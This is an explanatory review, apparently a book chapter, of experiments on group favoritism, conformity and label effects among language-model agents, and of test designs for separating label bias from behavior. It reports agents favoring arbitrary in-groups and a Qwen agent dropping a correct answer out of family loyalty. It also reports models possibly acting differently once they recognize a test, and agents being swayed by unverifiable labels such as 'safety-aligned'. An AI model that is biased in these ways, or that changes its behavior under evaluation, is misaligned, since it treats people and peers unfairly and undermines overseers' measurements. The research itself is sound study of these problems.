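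The name may have acted as an instruction as well as a reminder, because "conformity experiment" suggests that the participant should conform. Either way, a researcher who tested only the named version would have concluded that the model was extremely susceptible to social pressure.

Wang and colleagues' study is the favoritism study most vulnerable to models' memory of Tajfel's experiment, since it combines 13-column matrices with students from one school in two groups. But a model that was only reproducing Tajfel's results should have kept discriminating when the other group was human, because all of Tajfel's participants were human. Lee's simulation includes compliments and alliances, so it looks much less like a textbook experiment. Bose's study also found unequal treatment of invented groups, although less than of the painters' groups. Memory of the original study therefore probably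 doesn't explain all of the favoritism, but it could inflate the measurements.

Recognizing the test could also hide a model's bias. Bose cites research in which models that detected a test changed their behavior, in some cases by refusing more often. The perfectly even splits from gpt-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 may reflect impartiality, or they may be the safe answer to an obvious test of fairness. Researchers could test this by putting the same choice inside ordinary work, such as having an agent divide computing time between two equally capable helpers whose arbitrary team names appear only in their message headers. If the agent still split the time evenly, recognition would be a much less likely explanation.

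## Do language-model agents follow the group label or the group's history?

When giving points away leaves them worse off, most language-model agents respond more to their group's history than to its label. In Chen's experiments, agents favored whichever group they had seen their own group's members favor, even if it was the other group. The label still had a small effect by itself, and agents used it to decide how to treat strangers.

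### Ten rounds of sharing points

Chen put eight agents into two groups of four with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A program recorded each division in the logs of the agents involved. By the end, an agent's log had about 30 entries, ten for the divisions it had made and about 20 for those in which it had received points. Each entry included the agents' names and groups.

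Chen then gave each agent a series of single decisions, each in a separate call to the model, so the agent had no memory of its earlier answers. The tests came in pairs that differed in only one way, such as whether the prompt included the log. Chen ran about 4,400 of these eight-agent societies and some larger ones, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

The test decisions came in two versions. In the first, the agent divided ten points between two others, and the prompt stated that it would receive nothing either way. In the second, it could also keep points for itself. Chen found no published minimal group study of language models in which giving points left the giver with fewer. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had agents allocate resources between two recipients.

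### Two effects by subtraction

Chen measures favoritism, F, as the in-group member's points minus the out-group member's points. Two subtractions then separate the label from the history:

cue effect = F(labels, no history) − F(no labels, no history)

history effect = F(labels and history) − F(labels, no history)

Chen publishes these two effects for each model, but not the scores used to calculate them. The scores are easy to reconstruct if we assume that F is zero when the agent has neither labels nor history. This is reasonable because the agent then can't tell which recipient belongs to its group. The table shows the reconstructed scores for gpt-4.1-mini.

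| What gpt-4.1-mini receives | F when giving is costless | F when giving is costly |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, no history | 0 | 0 |
| Labels, no history | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| Labels and history | 6.65 | 5.61 |

In the costly version, the cue effect is 1.84 − 0 = 1.84 and the history effect is 5.61 − 1.84 = 3.77. In the costless version, the cue effect is 6.23 and the history effect is 0.42.

Adding a cost to giving changes the bottom row much less than the middle one. With both labels and a history, gpt-4.1-mini favors its group by about six points whether or not giving has a cost. The history adds more in the costly version mainly because the label alone has less effect there.

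### What a cost changes

The same pattern appears in most of the other models, though a few show almost no effect of either kind.

| Model | Cue effect, costless | Cue effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
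| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Without a cost, the cue effect was above 3 points in 12 of the 15 OpenAI models. Adding the cost reduced the effect in all 12, from a median of more than 6 points to about 2. With the cost, the history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of the 15 models.

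Chen attributes the small costless history effects to a ceiling. If the label alone leads an agent to give nearly everything to its own group, a history can't add much. This fits gpt-5.6-terra, whose two effects add up to the maximum of 10 in both versions. It doesn't fit gpt-4.1-mini as well, because that model reached only 6.65 and could have become more biased.

When agents had no points of their own at stake, part of the cue's effect came from one sentence in the prompt. When Chen deleted "you receive nothing either way", the share of decisions that gave one recipient all ten points fell from more than half to 25%. Adding an option for the agent to keep points reduced that share to zero.

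### Generosity and favoritism

A lead in points depends on both how many points an agent gives away and how unevenly it divides them. In Chen's prompt tests without a history, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label gave the in-group member a lead of about 2.6. With six points left to divide, that lead means a split of about 4.3 to 1.7, or 72% for the in-group member, although Chen describes the division as almost even. When agents couldn't keep points, gpt-4.1-mini's lead was 6.23, or 81% for the in-group member. The label's influence on the division therefore seems to have weakened much less than the smaller lead suggests.

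The history effect has the same problem, because a history also made agents more generous. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, while all agents with one except gpt-6-astra and gpt-4.1-nano kept at most 2.8. Suppose an agent without a history keeps six points, gives three to the in-group member and gives one to the out-group member. After ten friendly rounds, it keeps nothing and gives them 7.5 and 2.5. The gap between the two members has grown from 2 points to 5, although the in-group member gets 75% of the gift both times.

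Giving away more points can't explain the whole effect of history in gpt-4.1-mini. If the model kept four of its ten points without a history, giving away all ten in the same proportions would have raised the in-group's lead from 1.84 to only about 3.1, but the lead with a history was 5.61. For other models, it would also be useful to measure the in-group's share of the points given away.

### Histories written in advance

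In a live game, an agent's choices help create the history that later influences it. To control that history, Chen replaced the ten rounds with scripts. In one script, each group favored itself; in another, everyone split the points evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favored the other group.

In another script, an individual's record conflicted with their group's. Each group favored its own members, but the in-group member in the test had always given the agent 0 to 2 points out of ten, while the out-group member had given it 8 to 10. The agent saw the two candidates' names but not their group labels. The table shows favoritism in the costly version, where a negative number means the agent favored the out-group member.

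| Model | Each group favors itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
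| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 18 models favored the other group after seeing their own group do so. This is strong evidence against a fixed preference for the in-group. It also makes it unlikely that the models were reproducing memorized results from Tajfel's experiments, because then they should have favored their own group regardless of its scripted history.

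When the insider was stingy and the outsider generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, and the four smallest gave more to the insider. Showing the labels changed some of these choices. For example, gpt-4.1 favored the generous outsider by 1.62 points without visible labels, but favored the stingy insider by 0.5 points with them. Both candidates' records were the same in the two tests, so its cooperation depended partly on the label.

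The scripts also explain why gpt-6-astra had seemed impartial. In live games it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so every history it helped to create was even. But it showed strong favoritism after a script in which groups favored themselves. Its favoritism was still 4.96 when Chen included only the other agents' allocations from that script, but 0.23 with only its own past allocations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. An agent like this could be fair among copies of itself but biased in a population whose groups already favor themselves.

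### Familiar names and fresh aliases

In the scripted tests, agents could favor their group without seeing the candidates' labels because the log had already identified everyone's group. To confirm this, Chen gave the candidates new names and left the log unchanged. With labels hidden, nothing connected either candidate to the log, and favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

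The more informative test used new names with visible labels. In 11 of the 15 models, the new names made practically no difference, and in the other four they shifted favoritism by at most 1.4 points. An agent apparently needs only a familiar name or a label to apply what it has learned about the group.

The agents also applied a group's history to newcomers who shared its label. Chen added one line to the log to announce that two newcomers had joined, one in each group, and had not yet interacted with anyone. For gpt-4.1-mini, the history effect was 3.49 points toward these newcomers, almost as large as the 3.77 points toward familiar peers.

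Chen misdescribes Lee's findings in presenting the alias test as a correction to earlier work. Chen cites Lee as interpreting favoritism without labels as a lasting bias that standard audits miss, but Lee's agents showed practically no bias when labels were hidden, because they never learned their peers' groups. Lee's warning about audits concerned counts of actions when labels were visible.

Both studies therefore indicate that agents need some way to know who belongs to which group, but their results differ more on what the label does by itself. In one example from Lee's logs, an agent had the same trust score of 0.50 for two peers, yet it complimented the one from its own group and stayed neutral toward the other. Lee's agents gave up nothing by complimenting a peer, so Chen's results suggest that the bias might shrink if being friendly meant giving something up.

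### Moving to another group

An agent that favors Blue might have learned either "give to Blue" or "give to my own group". Chen's experiments on changing groups can distinguish these rules. They used three groups of four agents with different amounts of wealth. After ten rounds, each agent could move to another group for free and take its wealth with it.

Agents rarely changed groups. Chen made 2,304 free offers to switch, and eight of the 15 OpenAI models accepted none. Six others accepted at most 10%. Members of the poorest group rarely moved to a richer one, and usually explained that their groupmates had returned their support. An invitation from the richest other group was more persuasive for some of the weaker models. All the gpt-4o-mini agents and 93% of the gpt-4o agents accepted it, but at most 3% did in six of the stronger models.

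Chen also tested each agent in continuations of the game in which it had switched groups, whether or not it had chosen to. The agent then divided points between two strangers, one with its old group's label and one with its new group's. In 14 of the 15 models, agents favored the new label, and gpt-5.6-terra did so by 9.8 points. These agents had evidently not learned a rule as simple as "give to Blue". But if the new group's members treated them well in the scripted rounds after the switch, the agents may have had reasons other than the label to favor that group.

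Agents using gpt-5.6-luna still favored familiar members of their old group by 3.6 points, while those using gpt-5.6-terra favored the new group over them by 6.0. In three models, including gpt-5.6-terra, 79% to 89% of agents said they still preferred their old group while giving their points to the new one.

Agents given a new group label weren't fully accepted either. In 11 models, agents choosing between an established member of their group and a newcomer gave the established member about nine points and the newcomer about one.

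### Conformity or repayment?

Chen concludes that agents conform to the behavior they have observed in their group, use labels to extend it to strangers, and stop following it when they know an individual's record. The scripts rule out fixed loyalty as an explanation, but they don't fully separate conformity from reciprocity.

The agents' logs make it hard to tell whether an agent is copying its group or repaying good treatment. Apart from the agent's own decisions, its log records only the times someone gave it points. The agent has gained if its group favors its own members and lost out if its group favors the other side, so either motive would lead to much the same choices. When Chen separated the two motives, using the stingy insider and the generous outsider, the stronger models favored repayment.

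Repayment is a weaker explanation for how the agent treats strangers, because they have given it nothing. But an agent could repay a whole group for what some of its members did, as Yamagishi suggests people do. A better test would use a log in which the agent only watches other agents share with each other. If it still copied its group, repayment could not be the reason.

Some of the favoritism may come from neither source. When Chen's script contained only the agent's own past allocations, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favored the in-group by at least 4.5 points. With no other agent to copy or repay, they may have continued a pattern in the log, as a model trained to continue text naturally would.

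Chen also uses the word "norm", which implies that agents have expectations about what members do or should do. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that researchers can't infer such expectations from behavior alone, because imitation and strategic self-interest can produce the same cooperation. In its experiment, 12 agents played a game in which each could contribute up to ten points to a shared pot. After every round, each agent was asked privately what contribution was typical and what was acceptable. Agents tended to move toward the amounts they had named. Asking also raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points on average, so the questions changed the behavior they were meant to explain. Chen's questionnaires covered attachment, warmth and mood, but not what agents thought their group expected.

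In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) distinguish conforming because others may be right from conforming to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. Up to five of the six models they tested did both, and measurements inside the models suggested that the two kinds of conformity may work differently. In Chen's game, an agent might treat the log as a guide to how people play or might try to fit in.

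A label can also affect whom an agent conforms to. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven peers with whom the models had no history. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the prompt mentioned no groups, 16.4% when the peers shared the model's meaningless color label, and 4.2% when the peers had the other color. When the models were asked to reason step by step, the rates were much closer together, at 6.7%, 8.0% and 4.8%. So conformity and the label aren't entirely separate explanations, although the models gave up nothing by conforming, as in the version of Chen's task that requires no sacrifice.

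### Betrayal, apology and a shared prize

Chen also used the conformity account to predict how agents would react to new events. In one experiment, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along with them. In 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents then gave much less to the groupmates who had only gone along. They usually kept eight or nine of their points rather than give them to the other group.

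Next, the offenders apologized, they returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, agents using gpt-5.6-terra favored their group by 6.1 points after an apology, 6.9 after repayment, 9.3 after a reprimand and 2.3 if nothing had happened. The reprimand worked best in 14 of the 15 models.

Chen expected this, because a reprimand shows what the group as a whole approves of. But it also shows the victim that the other members are now on its side, which should matter just as much to an agent that cares how they will treat it. Bystanders provide more direct evidence that observation matters. Agents that only watched a groupmate being mistreated reported feeling less attached to their group, with a drop about half as large as the victim's. However, this result is about what the agents said about their group,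 not how they shared points.

Chen wrongly predicted that agents would become more generous to the group in general if a member won a tournament and shared the prize with the group. In all but the two smallest models, agents' treatment of uninvolved members changed by no more than 0.15 points. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm only from repeated behavior. That is possible, but they don't need much repetition, since the history effect in gpt-5.6-terra had reached 7.4 points after two rounds.

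### Wording, ceilings and a reluctant model

The history effect depends heavily on wording in some models. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 in gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 in gpt-4o. In nine stronger models, it stayed above 2 points with all four wordings. Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for those nine.

Many of the stronger models have a different problem, a ceiling effect. After a history in which each group favored itself, they gave the in-group every point they didn't keep, so further changes were hard to detect. The older gpt-4 models leave more room to measure such changes, but several are also the most sensitive to wording.

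Most of the main comparisons used only eight societies per model and condition. The effects are often large enough that eight is adequate. For gpt-4.1-mini, the 95% interval for the costly history effect runs from 2.95 to 4.59. But that interval covers only variation between societies with the same prompt, and the result from the plain-prose prompt is far outside it. Agreement among 13 OpenAI models is also weaker evidence than agreement among 13 unrelated models would be, because the OpenAI models share a developer.

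Claude Opus 5.5 fits the conformity explanation least well. It followed its group when the group favored the other side (−3.23), but hardly at all when the group favored itself (0.83). Chen calls this asymmetric conformity, in which the model copies generosity toward the other side but not favoritism toward its own.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models readily went along with an answer close to their own, but hardly ever with one far from it. Opus 5.5 usually splits points evenly, which is midway between favoring one side and favoring the other, so distance in points can't explain its behavior. The model may instead have learned during training that favoring one's own group is unfair in a way that giving extra to outsiders is not. Chen tested three Claude models but not the most capable one, so it isn't clear how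 common this reluctance is.

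## How can swapping labels show what an agent responds to?

Swapping labels creates combinations of label and behavior that training left out, such as a helpful partner in the other team's color. If an agent's cooperation changes when only the label changes, the agent is responding at least partly to the label.

### The two-by-two test

A complete test needs four cases, because the partner can have the agent's own marker or the other one, and can cooperate or not. Suppose a researcher freezes an agent so that it can't learn, runs it many times in each case and records how often the agent cooperates. These rates are invented for illustration.

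| Partner's marker | Partner cooperates | Partner doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Giving the partner the agent's own marker raises cooperation by 0.6 in both columns (0.9 − 0.3 and 0.7 − 0.1). Making the partner cooperative raises it by 0.2 in both rows. So the marker affects this agent's cooperation three times as much as the partner's behavior does.

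Games like those in training include only the top-left and bottom-right cells, because teammates help and opponents don't. The difference between those cells is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is the sum of the two effects. An agent with a marker effect of 0.1 and a behavior effect of 0.7 would produce the same 0.8. The other two cells supply the missing information, because the difference between them, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, is the marker effect minus the behavior effect. With both figures, the researcher can solve for each effect:

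marker effect = (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6

behavior effect = (0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.2

The next table compares this agent with three others that would look identical in training.

| Agent | Own, cooperates | Own, doesn't | Other, cooperates | Other, doesn't | Marker effect | Behavior effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Follows only the marker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
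| Follows only behavior | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Requires both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last agent shows why researchers should publish all four rates. Its partner's behavior changes its rate by 0.8 when the two share a marker and has no effect when their markers differ, so the average effect of 0.4 describes neither case.

With 100 independent trials in each cell, the effects in the first example would have a margin of error of about 0.08. That margin applies only to the agent tested, because an agent from another training run could have learned a different rule.

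### Before and after the partner has acted

When an agent first meets a partner, the partner hasn't yet done anything that could affect the agent's choice. A test limited to first meetings can therefore detect only the marker effect. A test run only after many rounds can miss a bias that determined which partners got a chance to show how they behave.

Measuring at both points shows whether the agent uses the marker as a temporary guide. If the marker effect falls from 0.6 to 0.1 while the behavior effect rises from 0 to 0.7, the agent relied on the marker until it had better evidence from behavior. If the marker effect is still 0.6 after ten rounds of clear evidence, the agent isn't giving behavior much weight.

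Psychologists similarly distinguish general trust in strangers from trust based on a particular person's record. *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, a study of repeated trust games, reports that general trust is biased toward the in-group and that trust based on a person's record replaces it as people interact.

Telga, de Lemus and colleagues used a design close to the two-by-two test in *Category-Based Learning About Deviant Outgroup Members Hinders Performance in Trust Decision Making* (2018). On each trial, a participant could keep €1 or entrust it to a partner, who received €5 and returned either €2.50 or nothing. Partners in one group returned money 75% of the time and those in the other 25% of the time, except that one of the four people in each group returned it at the other group's rate. Trusting a partner earned about €1.88 on average at the higher rate and €0.63 at the lower one,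 so participants earned most by learning each person's record.

In the first block, all partners returned money half the time, so the researchers could measure any bias participants already had. Later, participants judged in-group partners by their individual records, but the group's record affected their decisions about out-group partners. An earlier experiment with a very similar design found the reverse, so the direction of the result is uncertain. The groups were also based on gender or ethnicity, so the labels were not meaningless.

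One partner's behavior can also affect how people treat the next stranger with the same marker. In *Trust over repeated interactions*, Chang, Abascal and Baldassarri (2026) randomly gave White Americans a White or Latino partner who was either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Participants whose Latino partner had kept all the money were less likely to choose a Latino partner for the second round than those whose Latino partner had shared it. But when the experimenters assigned the second partner, the first partner's behavior had no overall effect on how much participants sent. Tests on artificial agents should therefore include both the partner whose behavior the agent has seen and a stranger with the same marker.

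### Which marker to change

Suppose a red agent helps a cooperative red partner. It could be following any of three rules, and repainting different players helps separate them.

| Agent's rule | Partner becomes blue | Agent becomes blue | Red and blue change places for everyone | Colors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help red players | Stops helping | Keeps helping | Stops helping | Can't apply the rule |
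| Help players of my color | Stops helping | Stops helping | Keeps helping | Can't apply the rule |
| Help players who cooperate | Keeps helping | Keeps helping | Keeps helping | Keeps helping |

**Changing the partner's marker** shows whether the agent responds to it, but not whether the agent prefers red or prefers its own color.

Changing an agent's own marker shows whether it looks for players like itself or just for a familiar color. Köster and colleagues could run this test on their red agents. Language models often respond to their own label, since nearly all of Chen's models favored strangers from their new group after switching.

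**Exchanging all the markers** keeps the members of each side together and changes only what each side is called. It can reveal whether an agent prefers a particular color or name. Soffer and colleagues exchanged blue and green in their study of conformity, and the results changed by no more than 1%. The bias therefore came from whether a model and its peers shared a color, not from the color itself. But if an agent helps others of its own color, this test alone would show no change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores color.

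Hiding the markers shows how much the agent's behavior depends on seeing them, but not which rule the agent was following. The agent may also recognize individuals in other ways, so Chen had to replace familiar names as well as hide labels.

### When confusion looks like bias

An agent may do badly in the two new cells because it has never encountered them before. Suppose it cooperates 90% of the time with helpful teammates and 10% of the time with unhelpful opponents, but acts at random in the new cells, cooperating half the time. Its four rates are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so the formulas give a marker effect of 0.4 and a behavior effect of 0.4. An agent that gave equal weight to the marker and the behavior would produce the same numbers.

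Researchers can test whether an agent is reacting to novelty rather than group membership by making an equally unfamiliar change unrelated to groups, such as giving a teammate a striped hat. If cooperation falls just as much, novelty is probably the cause. They can also measure a skill that shouldn't depend on the partner's team, such as whether the agent can still reach the ball and pass it accurately. This helps distinguish an agent that plays well but passes only to players of its own color from one that can no longer play competently.

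In team games, the interpretation of a swap also depends on whether it changes a player's team or only its color. In Capture the Flag, for example, players can't zap their teammates. If a researcher makes a red agent's teammate blue without changing its team, the agent may keep zapping it with no effect, which would never have happened in training. If the researcher changes the teammate's team as well, zapping it is the correct move and isn't evidence of prejudice.

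### False names in groups of language models

Xavier Del Giudice and colleagues applied several of these changes to language models in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open-weight models, such as Qwen and Gemma, and played two games:

- **Leader Election.** In each round, every agent votes for a leader and sends its vote and a short message to two others. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds.
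- **Exclusion.** Agents vote to remove one another, and each removal takes about two-thirds of the votes. The group wins once few enough agents remain.

The group won or lost together, and no agent earned anything by supporting its own model family. In some runs, the prompt listed each agent's true family. In others, the researchers shuffled the names so that every agent, including the one reading the prompt, had a false family name. They also replaced the names with colors such as teal and coral. In the hidden-label runs, agents had only individual names, such as agent_3.

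Del Giudice and colleagues built an agreement graph, a network of links between agents, to find out who followed whom. Suppose agent 1 messages agent 2 in five rounds, and in three of them agent 2's next vote matches the one agent 1 sent. The link from agent 1 to agent 2 then has a strength of 3/5, or 0.6. A separate program grouped the agents into clusters using the number of matches, which is three in this example. The researchers then compared the clusters with the labels using a score called adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 when the two match no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

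The table gives the scores for nine agents from three equally large families.

| Labels in the prompt | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Announced families | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Colors matching the families | Colors | 0.43 | 0.82 |
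| Shuffled colors | Colors | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colors | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

With true names, the clusters could have formed because agents followed the label or because similar models make similar choices. Shuffling the names separates these explanations, and the clusters followed the announced families much more closely than the true ones. Color labels had a similar effect, so the names' reputations can't be the whole reason. All the settings with visible labels passed the researchers' statistical test for factions, and none of those with hidden labels did.

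True families also passed the test in two of the shuffled settings, both with nine agents in families of four, three and two. With those sizes, everyone could get a false name only if all the members of one family got the same false name, so the true and announced groups partly overlapped.

The false names don't seem to have confused the models. When asked which family they belonged to, models without a label named the right one only 35% of the time. Those with a false label repeated it 78% of the time and named their true family 11% of the time. Text from a model's own family was slightly more predictable to it, with or without labels, but this effect was too weak to explain the clusters. The pattern also changed little when the researchers removed Gemma or gave all the models the same sampling settings.

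The alignment score reflects both whom an agent messages and whom it follows. An agent that mostly messages peers with its own label has more chances to match votes with them, even if it would persuade outsiders just as easily. The experiment therefore shows that labels affect which agents align, but not how much agents discount what outsiders say. It also doesn't vary partners' behavior independently of their labels, so it can't compare the effects of the two.

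### The cost of visible names

Groups that knew their members' true families took longer to agree and failed more often.

| Game and group size | Success, labels hidden | Success, true names | Rounds, labels hidden | Rounds, true names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
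| Exclusion, 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |

The researchers' headline result, a fall in success from 96% to 81%, matches the average of the first five rows. The losses ranged from 4 points in the smallest election to more than 32 in the 12-agent version of Exclusion, which accounts for over two-fifths of the average fall. In the same five settings, groups with shuffled names succeeded 86% of the time, so false names also lowered success, though less than true ones did. These figures cover family names but not colors.

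True names also made the groups do worse on a task with correct answers. Agents discussed 198 difficult science questions and elected a leader, whose answer became the group's. With nine agents, the share of correct answers fell from 82% to 75%, and with 12, from 72% to 64%. In one game, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". A round later, it switched to the wrong answer. The group then elected the other Qwen agent and got the question wrong.

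### Factions or a way to coordinate?

Agents might use labels to reach agreement rather than because they prefer their own kind. In an election with 25 equally good candidates, agreeing to back a Qwen agent helps by narrowing the field. Ozaita and colleagues' simulated agents similarly relied on markers to choose between equally good conventions.

Exclusion makes this explanation especially plausible. With three families of three, the group wins once only three agents remain, so keeping one family and removing the other two is an obvious plan. Agents can form this plan from colors as easily as from family names, and colors produced the highest alignment score in the table, 0.95. Agents also used more words about coordination when names were false than when they were true. In the 12-agent version of Exclusion, for instance, they used "team" 440 times with false names and 310 times with true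 ones.

However, agents didn't need labels to coordinate. Groups with hidden labels elected a leader in seven or eight rounds on average and almost never failed. Visible labels made agreement harder, which they shouldn't have done if they were only a convenient way to agree. When families differed in size, the largest would also have been a natural choice, but labels hindered agreement about as much in those groups as in groups with families of equal size.

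The agents could still have been using the labels to try to coordinate, without success. If every agent starts by proposing a candidate from its own family, three families will have three candidates, and none will get three-quarters of the votes. That would explain both the clusters and the delays, but starting with one's own family is itself a form of in-group preference. Some messages also went beyond coordination. For example, one agent, a Qwen model labeled GPT, wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". The election prompt may have encouraged this, because it described the leader as speaking to humans on behalf of the group, which gave agents a reason to care who won.

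A better test would give everyone a simple rule for breaking ties, such as backing the candidate with the lowest number. Agents that used labels only to coordinate should then abandon their own family's candidate, and the group should agree about as quickly as it does without labels. If agents kept backing their own family's candidate despite the rule, they would be showing something closer to loyalty.

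### The same answer from a different group

Soffer and colleagues' study isolates the marker effect more directly, because only the peers' labels change. The seven peers follow the same script each time, and the model has already answered the question correctly on its own.

The researchers also tried having one of the seven peers give the correct answer. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer when they responded without reasoning first and the groups were meaningless colors. With no groups and no correct peer, they adopted it 13.3% of the time.

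| Group that gave the wrong answer | No correct peer | Correct peer from the model's group | Correct peer from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Other group | 4.2% | 2.2% | 5.4% |

A correct answer from an outsider made models more likely to accept their own group's mistake. This may be because a single peer with a different color makes the division between the groups more noticeable. The effect mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

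This design leaves out half of the two-by-two test, because the majority is always wrong. A model that adopts an out-group's answer only 4.2% of the time may be judging the answers well, or it might reject that group just as often when the group is right. To find out, researchers would need questions that the model gets wrong on its own, with correct majorities from both groups.

Labels that seem informative had a larger effect. When the prompt gave the model no group of its own, it adopted a wrong answer 19.6% of the time from peers with a safety credential, such as "safety-aligned", and 6.2% of the time from peers without one. Telling the model that it also lacked the credential made it more likely to follow a majority without one, but no more likely than it was to follow peers with no labels. A claim to be trustworthy, which the model could not verify, therefore mattered more than belonging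 to the same group.

### Removing "yours" and "theirs" from a debate

Hiding labels can reduce a different bias, toward or against an agent's own earlier answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied debates in which copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The usual prompt identifies each agent's own answer. Choi and colleagues removed this information and put the answers in random order.

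In one mathematical model, an agent has some belief in each answer and adds more for each response it reads. Suppose it starts with 3 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in its peer's. If it adds one unit for each response, the totals are 4 and 3, so it keeps its answer 57% of the time (4/7). If the arguments stay the same but the agent gives the peer label more weight, adding three units for a response labeled as a peer's and one for its own, the totals are 4 and 5, and it switches 56% of the time (5/9).

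Choi and colleagues measured the bias as the rate at which agents switched to a peer's answer minus the rate at which they kept their own, counting only cases where the two answers differed. Because the agents are copies, neither answer should be better supported on average, so an unbiased agent should have a gap near zero. On medical questions, Qwen-32B switched 80.0% of the time and kept its answer 19.2% of the time, a gap of 0.608. Without the labels, the gap was 0.024.

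Labels pushed agents toward the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of models and tests. One might expect the opposite if agents treated "self" as the ultimate in-group. Anonymity didn't always remove the gap. On the medical questions, Llama-8B went from favoring its peer by 0.151 to favoring itself by 0.157 when the answers were made anonymous, perhaps because it could still recognize its own answer from the wording.

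Removing the labels made debates less likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, but had little effect on overall accuracy. In Qwen-32B's medical debates, agents abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, but they also replaced a wrong answer with a peer's correct one 15% less often. The labels were irrelevant to the questions, so removing them gave the agents no new evidence about which answer was right.

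### When to hide labels

Hiding labels requires no retraining, and it works best when the labels contain nothing the agents need. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that agents receive only relevant information about what their peers can do. The orchestrator, the program that assigns work and keeps records, can still have each agent's model family. Designers would have to word the descriptions of agents carefully, because "database specialist" is another shared label if it describes five agents, and colors alone were enough to divide the groups.

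Agents sometimes need group labels to do their task. A player in Capture the Flag has to know which players are opponents, and an agent handling private records has to know which peers have permission to read them. In such cases, hiding the label would remove information the task requires along with the bias. If the label does predict how partners behave, hiding it would also make an agent's first guesses about them worse.

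Choi and colleagues gave some agents the persona of a doctor and found that anonymity reduced agreement with the doctor and with a general assistant by one-third in both cases. However, the two personas were about equally accurate on the medical questions, so the result can't show how anonymity would affect agreement if one agent knew much more than the others.

It often makes sense to hide agents' groups but keep their individual names. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents could still recognize agent_3 from one round to the next, so they could have learned whether its advice was good. Anonymous debate prevents this. That may not matter in a debate of a round or two, but agents that work together for weeks could not judge peers by their records.

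Even when labels are hidden, agents that work together for longer might reveal their model family through their writing style or by introducing themselves, though no message mentioned a family in the 12-agent games with hidden labels. Hiding labels also doesn't change the model, so the bias can return when a later prompt names a group. Soffer and colleagues therefore suggest having each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. They also recommend verifying labels outside the model, since anyone who can write a label into the prompt can influence whom the agent believes.

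## What does a foreign teammate reveal?
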